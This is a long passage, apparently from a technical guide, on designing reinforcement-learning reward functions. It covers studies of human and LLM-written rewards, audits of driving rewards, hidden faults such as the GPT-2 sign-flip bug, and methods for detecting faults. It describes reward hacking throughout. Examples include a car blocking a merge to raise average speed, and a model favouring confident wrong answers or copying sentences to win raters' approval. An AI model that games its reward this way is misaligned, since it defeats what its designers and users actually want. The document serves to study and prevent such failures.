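P23 ranked the four states sensibly, with being fed and not thirsty at the top and being hungry and thirsty at the bottom. From transcripts of what people said as they worked, Booth and colleagues found that 83% had set rewards this way, by judging each state against the others. They think this is the main cause of the invalid rewards. A learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in for ever may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

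Participant P25 reasoned that being both hungry and thirsty was the worst state and set the reward for that state to −1, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. But an agent has to be hungry and thirsty on every walk back from the food, so this reward penalizes the trip it is supposed to make. With food 9 steps away, a successful trip under P25's reward averages 0.09 per step, while drinking forever earns 0.3 per step. Another participant, P5, pointed out this problem before changing the reward.

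Only about 30% of people mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep collecting it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still chose a reward with this fault, so knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough without adding up the rewards.

These results come from one small environment and an hour's work per person. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, including seven undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Professionals with more time might do better, but their tasks are usually much harder, they rarely have an exact task metric to check against, and their rewards have more than four numbers to set.

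### Letting a language model do the tuning

Designers can now use a language model to run this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes Eureka, the 2023 system that established this approach, and compares it with its successors. The model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent with each, keeps the reward whose agent did best on the task, and gives the model a summary of how the value of each term changed during training. The model then writes the next batch. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, success rates across eight rewards ranged from 0% to 89%.

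Results normally vary this much from one reward function to the next. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average reward function an LLM writes fails, so the designer needs many attempts to find a good one.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds and found two recurring faults. One is *reward flooding*, in which the agent piles up bonuses without finishing the task. The other is misreading the environment's interface, for example the meaning of a variable. In a maze where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after up to three rounds of short trial runs and corrections.

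In a smaller version of the maze, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without shaping, and the model's first reward lowered this to 85.3%. In a room with a strip of lava, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%, and corrections raised it only to 54.4%. Like the people in the study, the model shaped rewards that were better left alone, although it had been instructed to shape them.

The trial runs may also contribute less than the large gains suggest. Wang and colleagues compared corrected rewards with first attempts by models given the same full description of the interface and the same warnings about typical faults. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

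Early trials can mislead an automated search in another way. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, copied a partly trained agent, continued training each copy for a short time with a different reward, and compared the results on the task. Early in training, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress. Later, a different reward won consistently. On a simulated robot-arm task, they compared three schedules, with eight runs of each:

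| Training schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward close to the task metric throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Reward for progress at first, then a switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same, with a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The runs varied a lot, and with rewards written by language models, the best schedule differed from one set of candidates to another, so Wu and colleagues don't recommend a fixed warm-up. But a designer who chooses a reward after a few minutes of training may be choosing the one that suits an agent that has just started learning.

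### What more searching achieves

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, is the broadest comparison so far. It tested six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods trained 40 agents per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth trained far fewer. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of only the current best one, did best overall. The other five were hard to tell apart.

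Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly adjusted the weights and rarely changed the structure. With a budget of 16 candidates, writing them all at once worked as well as revising them over several rounds on seven of the ten tasks. Revision helped on the other three, which were harder tasks where a single round did worst.

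The comparison also covers 30 refinements to the loop, such as giving the model tips on reward design or feedback on each term. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the agent from the point in training when its return was highest
- summarising the feedback
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

The researchers tried 24 combinations of such choices on four tasks and used the results to build two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. Because this was also tuning by trial and error, they checked the ranking again without any task they had used in development, and it held. The people in Booth and colleagues' study had no such check.

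However, the researchers used only one learning algorithm for each set of tasks and trained every candidate reward with it. The results therefore don't show whether the winning rewards would still work with another algorithm. Many hand-written rewards failed when the algorithm changed. An automated search could test each candidate in several setups, but this would require more training.

The quality of a search's result also depends on how accurately it measures success. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed closely with the benchmark scores for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78), but much less closely for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26).

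Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The learned policies flailed their limbs. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, and most of the methods had used it to choose between candidates.

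In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough force to cause severe pain, but it is hard to see in a video.

Some methods have a model judge images of the agent performing the task instead of using a benchmark score. Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as the human raters on poor and mediocre policies. On good ones, its ratings were off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model was therefore least reliable at the end of a search, when it had to choose among the best candidates. However, both human raters were among the study's authors, and the differences between raters are uncertain because there were so few clips.

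## Checking a reward function on paper before training

Designers can find some faults without a trial run by writing down two things the agent might do, adding up the reward for each and comparing the totals. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* extends this idea with eight checks. A reward function that fails one of them either has a flaw or needs a closer look.

| Check | What the designer does | Failure means | What to change |
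|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Marks each term that gives advice instead of measuring an outcome | Flaw | Remove the advice, use a safe form of shaping, or keep it in a separate reward |
| Preference order | Compares the returns of two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way | Flaw | Correct the terms or weights |
| Risk tolerance | Calculates the accident rate the reward accepts | Flaw | Match the rate people accept |
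| Loopholes | Compares the return of a bad behaviour with that of a corrected version | Flaw | Stop rewarding the bad behaviour |
| Missing outcomes | Lists everything that matters and looks for each item in the reward | Warning | Add terms |
| Redundant terms | Looks for outcomes that two terms measure | Warning | Count each outcome once |
| Trial and error | Asks whether anyone tuned the reward to make an agent do better | Warning | Tune only declared shaping, or correct how the reward measures outcomes |
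| Incomplete description | Writes down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and what ends an episode | Warning | Fill the gaps |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. For ten of them, they tried to reconstruct every detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. The results describe research from those years, not the driverless cars on the road today.

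### Sorting outcomes from advice

To check for unsafe shaping, the designer asks whether each term measures something people want for its own sake. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used terms that fail this test. They rewarded cars for overtaking or penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, for steering anything but straight ahead and, in one case, for having the turn signal on. Such terms can encourage the wrong behaviour in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

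The sorting takes some judgement. A reward for keeping right amounts to advice in some American states, but in others keeping right is a legal requirement, so Knox and colleagues didn't count the publication that used this reward among the 13.

Shaping passes the check if it uses a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, such as potential-based shaping, or if the designer has a good argument that it is safe. None of the eight shaped rewards that the researchers examined closely met either condition. Only one of the papers that used these rewards discussed the harm from shaping. Its racing-game agent stayed in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, even where another line would have been better.

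In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing a reward without shaping first, then adding the shaping as a separate function. The designer can then plot the return with and without shaping during training. If the return with shaping rises while the return without it falls, the agent is pursuing the shaping reward at the expense of the task. If the two functions were combined into one reward, the designer would see only a rising curve.

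### A crash and a parked car

Checking preference order requires only addition. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, for a total of 3. A car that stays parked earns 0, so the reward function ranks it below the car that crashes.

Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for nine published rewards, leaving out a tenth because collisions seemed to be impossible in its task. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return. The table shows four of those seven, followed by the two that ranked the parked car higher.

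| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with steering commands (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a route planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

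(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, which also fits its later results.)

In the CARLA simulator, the reward was 1 per metre travelled, so a car that crashed halfway through a one-kilometre trip had already received 500. It received another 3 for speeding up to 60 km/h and lost 2 for leaving its lane in the crash. The penalty for wrecking the car was 0.00002, about the same size as the reward for moving forward 0.02 millimetres.

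A larger crash penalty doesn't help if another term outweighs it. In the 2020 reward, the penalty for a crash was 50, but a parked car lost about 6,000 in six minutes for not driving at the desired speed. At the roundabout, the reward function subtracted 1 for every second and 10 for a crash. If something blocked the road for longer than ten seconds, waiting would lose more reward than driving into it.

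The designer has to choose pairs of outcomes that reveal faults. The reward function for the coffee robot that drove into walls to save time would have passed a comparison between a crash and a delivery, but comparing a crash (−1.5) with running out of time (−10) would have exposed the fault.

A reward function can also be wrong when it gives equal returns to outcomes that should be ranked differently. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

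### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank all three outcomes correctly and still approve of terrible driving. Suppose a parked car returns 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip returns 10, and a crash halfway returns −20. If the car succeeds with probability p, its average return from setting off is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This is zero at p = 2/3, the *indifference point*, where driving and staying parked have the same return. The car completes two trips there for every crash. It drives 20 km on the two completed trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so it crashes once every 25 km. If it crashes less often than that, driving has a higher return than staying parked.

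A designer can run the calculation backwards to find the penalty for a given standard of safety:

| Return for a crash halfway | Share of trips that must succeed | Distance per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 66.7% | 25 km |
| −200 | 95.2% | 205 km |
| −2,000 | 99.5% | 2,005 km |
| −500,000 | 99.998% | about 500,000 km |

To demand no more than one crash per 500,000 km, the designer has to set the crash penalty at about 500,000, which is 50,000 times the reward of 10 for a successful trip. Few people would choose that number by intuition. A penalty of 20 looks large because it is twice the reward for success. In Knox's lecture the penalty is 50, and a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages a return of 4.

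Seven of the nine published rewards favour setting off even if a crash is certain, so only the last two in the earlier table have an indifference point. That point is one crash per 1.02 km for the reward for driving through a crowd, and one per 110 metres for the intersection reward. Knox and colleagues compared these rates with an estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which is roughly one crash per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that.

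The estimate is rough, because it assumes that alcohol multiplies a young driver's crash rate by 37. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where road safety hardly applies. The researchers also had to guess some speeds and distances, which affect the results. For the intersection they assumed a time limit of 20 seconds, but the same paper used 60 seconds where the driver's view was blocked. With 60 seconds, a parked car loses 3 instead of 1, and a car that crashes about every 50 metres scores as well as a parked one. But no reasonable change to these guesses would account for a gap of 2,000 to 1.

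The method works for any task with a safe default and a gamble. In a video game, the default might be to finish the level now, and the gamble might be to look for more points and risk running out of time.

Somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, since governments have put prices on some of the outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20, it would take 580,000 successful trips to offset one death. People can argue about whether that is enough, which is hard to do with a weight that has no units.

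### Learning under a large crash penalty

The main objection to such penalties is that they could teach an agent never to move. Suppose a completed trip returns 10, a crash returns −500,000, and a half-trained car completes 99.9% of its trips and crashes on the rest. Its average return is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 500,000, or about −490, so it does better by staying parked. It then learns as little as the walking robot that only stood still.

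Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives well, or with a small crash penalty that is raised in stages. With a crash return of −20, driving is worthwhile once the car completes more than two trips in three. When it completes more than 95%, the designer can change the crash return to −200, and continue in this way up to the full penalty. They would describe the lower penalties as temporary shaping and leave the true reward unchanged, because what counts as acceptable driving doesn't depend on how good the driver is.

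They didn't test this, but robotics researchers already use a similar schedule. For expert policies that each control one robot body, *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises all the penalty weights steadily from zero to their final values during training, and reports that this makes the exact weights matter less. This is decent evidence that staged penalties can work, but it doesn't show that they work at the scale needed for road safety. A car that meets the standard of one crash per 500,000 km crashes about once in 50,000 trips, which gives a learning algorithm very little experience of crashes.

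Software can also undo a large penalty. Some training programs *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns about this with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. Clipping to between −1 and 1 changes the collision reward to −1, so a single arrival offsets a crash. For 10-kilometre trips, the accepted crash rate rises from one per 10 million km to one per 15 km.

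Clipping can affect sums of terms too. The walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23 terms. The formula adds up 22 of them and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The positive terms in that sum come to at most 3.05 per step, before scaling for the length of the step, and each collision between parts of the robot's own body subtracts 2. Two collisions are therefore enough to reduce the sum to zero, and a third in the same step has no further effect. The clipping presumably stops the robot from gaining by falling over early, but a designer who reads only the list of weights would overestimate the penalties.

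### Missing and redundant terms

To find missing terms, such as one for the vase in the coffee robot's path, a designer needs a list of what matters. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome for driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications with no term for comfort, and say driving rewards consistently ignore fuel and other costs. Most of the rewards they reviewed were plain sums, which give safety no priority over progress.

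Their review comes closest to a later audit, though it sorts reward terms into categories and doesn't calculate returns. At least six publications appear in both reviews, so the two are not independent. There doesn't seem to be a comparable audit for robots, whose rewards often have more terms.

The obvious measure for filling a gap in a reward function may be wrong. If a designer measures progress as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues prefer the second taxi.

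Redundant terms cause the opposite problem by counting one outcome twice. In their example, one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, and both include damage to the car itself. With some invented prices, suppose the car can't avoid hitting either a kerb or somebody's fence:

| Choice | Actual damage | Collision term | Repair term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the kerb, damaging only the car | $2,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 | −4,000 |
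| Hit the fence, damaging only the fence | $3,000 | −3,000 | 0 | −3,000 |

Hitting the fence gets the higher total, although it does $1,000 more damage. Deleting the repair term would correct this choice, but the reward would then no longer discourage driving that wears out the brakes. A better fix is to keep all repair costs in the repair term and limit the collision term to harm to people and other property. The totals are then −2,000 and −3,000.

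Overlap between terms can be deliberate, so it is only a warning. Shi and Knox, for example, recommend using several measures of one objective to make gaming harder. They also give a method for removing terms that add nothing. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An outcome is *covered* if the reward includes it, or if it has direct causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of terms that covers everything the designer cares about.

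For example, if jerky driving and long trips were the only causes of passenger dissatisfaction, a reward with terms for both would not need a passenger survey. But if the diagram leaves out a cause, such as a dirty car, the reward leaves it out too. Replacing an outcome with its causes also moves the reward back towards advice about how to drive. Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the cheapest set, but they report no experiments with it.

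### How the reward came about

All eight driving teams that described their methods had used trial and error. This is only a warning sign, because tuning doesn't always overfit a reward. Knox and colleagues accept adjusting shaping that is separate from the true reward, and correcting the true reward when an agent's behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong thing. They object when a designer changes the true reward just because the agent learns better with the new version.

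Only one of the ten papers examined closely fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. These details can matter as much as the weights on the reward terms. Two of the papers used a discount factor of 0.99, but one used time steps of 0.1 seconds and the other used steps of two seconds. A reward one minute ahead is discounted to 0.2% of its value in the first case and 74% in the second. A reader who knows only the reward formula can't tell whether a crash a minute away would have any real effect on the agent's choices.

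### Choosing weights by asking questions

The check on preference order can also help a designer choose weights. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10, and the designer knows only that the penalty for a crash should be between 0 and 1,000,000. The designer can ask whether 50,000 deliveries would make up for one crash. If they would, the penalty should be less than 500,000, and if not, it should be more. Each such question halves the range, so 20 questions narrow it to a width of about 1.

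Shi and Knox extend this to several weights at once. Each question compares two made-up outcomes, and the answer rules out a large part of the remaining combinations of weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. The answers can never contradict each other, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage, because the method skips any question that earlier answers have settled. But this also means one careless answer can rule out the right weights for good, and no later answer will reveal the mistake.

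Someone also has to decide which terms to compare. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), two language models discuss this, one playing a person affected by the system and the other a facilitator. For a system that sets pandemic rules, they might settle on the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The next step is to choose the better of two made-up outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules. The method picks pairs of outcomes for which the weights that are still possible give the most conflicting rankings, and it changes at most two features at a time to make the choice easier.

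They tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. The resulting rewards matched the true reward's ranking of outcomes more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Giving the model a very detailed description of the true reward often worked no better than giving it none. This supports asking for comparisons instead of formulas, but the comparisons came from a known reward function or a language model, not from people. The test also used 500 outcomes recorded while an agent trained on the true reward, and an agent trained on the new reward might find behaviour that none of them contain.

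### Loopholes and learned rewards

Knox and colleagues check a suspected loophole by taking an example of bad behaviour, changing it just enough to make it acceptable, and comparing the returns of the two versions. This works well once somebody has thought of the behaviour. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that many driving reward functions reward speed or distance in any direction, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Anyone who knows about the bicycle that rode in circles could find this fault on paper.

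But people can compare returns only for behaviours they have thought of. The researchers whose simulated humanoid shuffled along on its hips probably wouldn't have listed that behaviour in advance. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and they consider searching for loopholes by hand impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

Part of the search can be automatic. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes writing the whole reward as an *automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions that can give different rewards in different conditions, such as bad weather. A model checker, a program that systematically explores what a formal model can do, can verify the design before training. It can find sequences of events that the designers didn't think of, but only if the model of the road includes everything that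 makes them possible.

The checks also assume that the reward is a formula. Many rewards are now *learned* by a neural network from examples of expert behaviour or from people's choices between two answers. The network has no list of terms to sort into outcomes and advice or to search for overlaps. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) warns that driving rewards learned from experts are hard to explain and may lead to unexpected behaviour. Knox and colleagues think their checks can only partly evaluate such rewards. A designer can compare the network's scores for a correct answer and a flattering wrong one, but without a formula, a good result for one pair doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

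## Finding faults that training scores conceal

Checks done on paper before training cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down. They miss other faults, and the training score can rise steadily while those faults remain. This can happen in four ways, and no single test catches all four.

A gain in one reward term can hide a loss in another. Suppose the coffee robot earns 10 for each delivery and 1 for each person it greets. After another week of training, its deliveries per shift have fallen from 5 to 4 and its greetings have risen from 5 to 20, so its total reward per shift has risen from 55 to 60. The same happened in Yuan and colleagues' maths training, where accuracy collapsed while the total reward rose.

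A faulty reward term can also go unnoticed because its value never changes during training. Suppose the designer meant to subtract 3 from the reward whenever the robot's battery runs flat, but typed +3. If training shifts last two hours and the battery lasts four, the term is always 0. When somebody later trains the robot on eight-hour shifts, it learns to run its battery flat.

Two errors can cancel each other out. Suppose the robot's sensor reports only half the true jerkiness of the ride, and the designer has settled on a penalty weight of 10 by trial and error. The effective weight is then 5, and gentle driving returns 40 − 25 = 15, more than racing or staying parked. If a technician fits an accurate sensor, the effective weight becomes 10 and the best policy is to stay parked.

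Finally, the agent may not yet be able to exploit a loophole. If the robot earns 10 whenever it puts a cup on a desk, the reward works as long as the robot can only slide cups off its tray. A robot with a good gripper could earn the reward repeatedly by picking up the same cup and putting it down again.

### A sign reversed twice

A real case of cancelling errors comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices. For a continuation y of a passage x, the reward was

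R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives to the continuation, and ρ is the probability the original model gave to it. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes drift away from normal text. If training has made a continuation 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 4.6β.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't print the faulty code. Their description fits a reversal of the penalty inside the formula, followed by a reversal of the whole:

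−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Because the penalty was reversed twice, it still kept the text fluent, but the score was reversed only once, so the model learned to write whatever people would like least. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, so that anyone rating the text could halt training. Logging r separately would also have helped, since r should have fallen while the reversed total rose. Comparing the model's text with the original model's would have helped too, and Ziegler and colleagues did collect such comparisons in runs where people kept rating new samples.

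### Loopholes that larger models find

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an agent's ability affects reward hacking. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, flying a plane in the video game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, trained agents on each faulty reward, and measured the true reward separately.

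The rewards had three kinds of fault. Some gave a term the wrong weight, some used the wrong measure of what the designer wanted, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

| Task | Fault in the training reward | Kind of fault | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
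| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health too small | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | No term for political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

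In four cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once their networks exceeded a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the clearest example, a car is joining a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop it on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to brake.

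An invented example shows how a car can raise the average speed by stopping instead of merging. Suppose that if the car merges, all 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it waits, the other 19 drive at 24 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 22.8. But if the car is stuck for ten minutes, the average commute rises to about 70 seconds. The car's commute can grow without limit, but its speed counts as zero in the average however long it waits.

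A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen both measures agree. Extrapolating from those tests wouldn't have helped much, because the larger networks behaved in a qualitatively different way.

Agents can become more capable through finer control or longer training, as well as through larger networks. In the traffic task, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same training reward but a lower true reward. In Riverraid, the reward that gave smoothness too little weight looked harmless as networks grew, but longer training exposed the fault, as the true reward first rose and then fell.

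A high correlation between the training reward and the true reward doesn't rule out such a fault. Among the cases Pan and colleagues examined, only the highway merge with the wrong measure had a negative correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how this can happen with a reward of the form

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a feature that people happened to reward, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on true quality. Suppose α is 0.5 and a model chooses between three answers:

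| Answer | Share before training | q | s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Confident | 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Poor | 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The reward has a correlation of 0.75 with true quality on the untrained model's answers. But training favours the confident answer, and the share of acceptable answers falls from 73% to 60%. Most of the correlation comes from the reward giving poor answers low scores, which matters less as those answers disappear.

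Pan and colleagues created the faults on purpose and chose what counted as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. This counts as a failure only because the true reward was based on cost. Many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment if they could afford it.

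Newer evidence from language models also limits the conclusion that more able agents are more dangerous. When Li and colleagues added a small reward for negative answers in 2026, their smaller Qwen model collapsed, while a larger one was almost unaffected. The pattern may depend on how hard the shortcut is to discover. An agent needs some skill to discover that stopping one car speeds up the rest, so more able agents are more likely to find that loophole. Any model can write a minus sign, however, and a model that can't earn the reward for correctness is the most likely to rely on that shortcut.

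### Detecting a change in behaviour

Because sudden changes give little warning, Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors. Each detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that a person has judged acceptable. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation. The average or range of these distances is the suspicion score.

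The table gives the chance that a problematic policy scores higher than an acceptable one, so guessing would get 50%. Both detectors use the Hellinger distance.

| Task and fault | Policies tested (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong measure | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
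| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did well on some tasks but little better than guessing on at least one, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The average distance nearly failed on the car stopped at the ramp, where a detector was most needed. The figures are also rough, because seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare. A score of 81% means that the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

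A more basic weakness is that the method measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether the difference is harmful, so it can't distinguish a worse policy from one that has found a better way to drive.

### Six tests and what each one catches

Designers can do better by combining several tests aimed at different kinds of concealment:

| Test | A gain covers a loss | A term never varies | Two errors cancel | The agent isn't able enough |
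|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log every term separately | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Keep a task metric outside the reward | Yes | No | If the result is already bad | Only once the agent uses the loophole |
| Remove one term and retrain | Yes | Yes | If the errors are in different terms | No |
| Vary the discount factor and layout | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Train longer and with a larger model | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
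| Read samples | Yes | No | If the result is already bad | Only once the agent uses the loophole |

Logging each reward term separately takes almost no effort. If one term falls while the total rises, another term is hiding the loss. If a term stays flat, training hasn't exercised it. That isn't always a problem, since the penalty for breaking vases should stay at zero, but the designer can stage the event and check the reward. Draining the battery once would have revealed the +3. Comparing the logged jerkiness with a separate measurement would have revealed the faulty sensor.

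*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, goes further by splitting up the agent's predictions. Many algorithms learn to estimate the return the agent can still expect, and this method learns a separate estimate for each reward term. For example, a robot might prefer a corridor with an estimated return of 6 to one with an estimated return of 5. If the 6 consists of 9 from deliveries and −3 from expected collisions, while the other corridor has no expected collisions, the designer can see that the robot is accepting crashes to make more deliveries.

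The task metric has to come from a different source than the reward. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to summarise text, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. These scores looked implausibly high. In most cases the model was copying whole sentences from the source, and people preferred the source's first three sentences to the human summaries even more often. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. People hired through the same company supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so the evaluation also failed to penalise copying. The copying did keep most summaries accurate, with the researchers themselves judging 55 of 60 to be accurate, compared with 12 of 60 from the original model.

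Removing a term and retraining shows what the term was doing. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty for drifting from normal text, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", so the penalty was necessary. Removing one term can also expose a fault in another that it was holding in check. In the five-step corridor with a discount factor of 0.99, suppose the robot gains 1 for each step towards the goal and loses 0.5 for every step in any direction. Going to the goal returns 12.1 and moving back and forth returns 0.25, so the reward favours reaching the goal. Removing the step penalty leaves the faulty hint described earlier, and moving back and forth then returns more than reaching the goal.

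This test can miss a fault that two terms both suppress. Two penalties each discouraged Hao's robot arm from moving back and forth to collect its progress reward, so removing just one might change nothing. With eight terms, there are eight single removals and 28 pairs to test, and each needs several training runs to separate real effects from chance.

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) presents a method that shows, without retraining, which part of an agent has improved. It splits each attempt at a question between a trained search agent and its untrained version. One version might write the searches while the other does the reasoning, decides when to stop and gives the answer. Trying all 16 ways of dividing these four roles shows how much each contributes to the gain from training, which was as large as 32 percentage points. Writing better searches never accounted for more than 15% of the gain.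 Without this breakdown, a designer who had added a reward term to improve the searches might have credited that term with the whole gain. Finding which reward term caused a gain still requires retraining, though, because the method only traces gains to parts of the agent.

Varying the discount factor and the layout activates inactive terms and can upset a balance between errors. It would expose the corridor hint that failed at a discount factor of 0.99, participant P23's reward that failed when food was far away, and the lack of a safety margin in Hao's reward, which was noticeable only with thicker pillars. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines and observed which goals the agents pursued in over 250 environments unlike those used in training. Even a correct reward needs this test, because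 an agent trained with it may still pursue the wrong goal in a new environment.

Training longer and with a larger model is the only test in the table meant to find loopholes the current agent can't use. If anyone plans to use a smaller model, the designer should also test one, given what happened to the smaller Qwen model.

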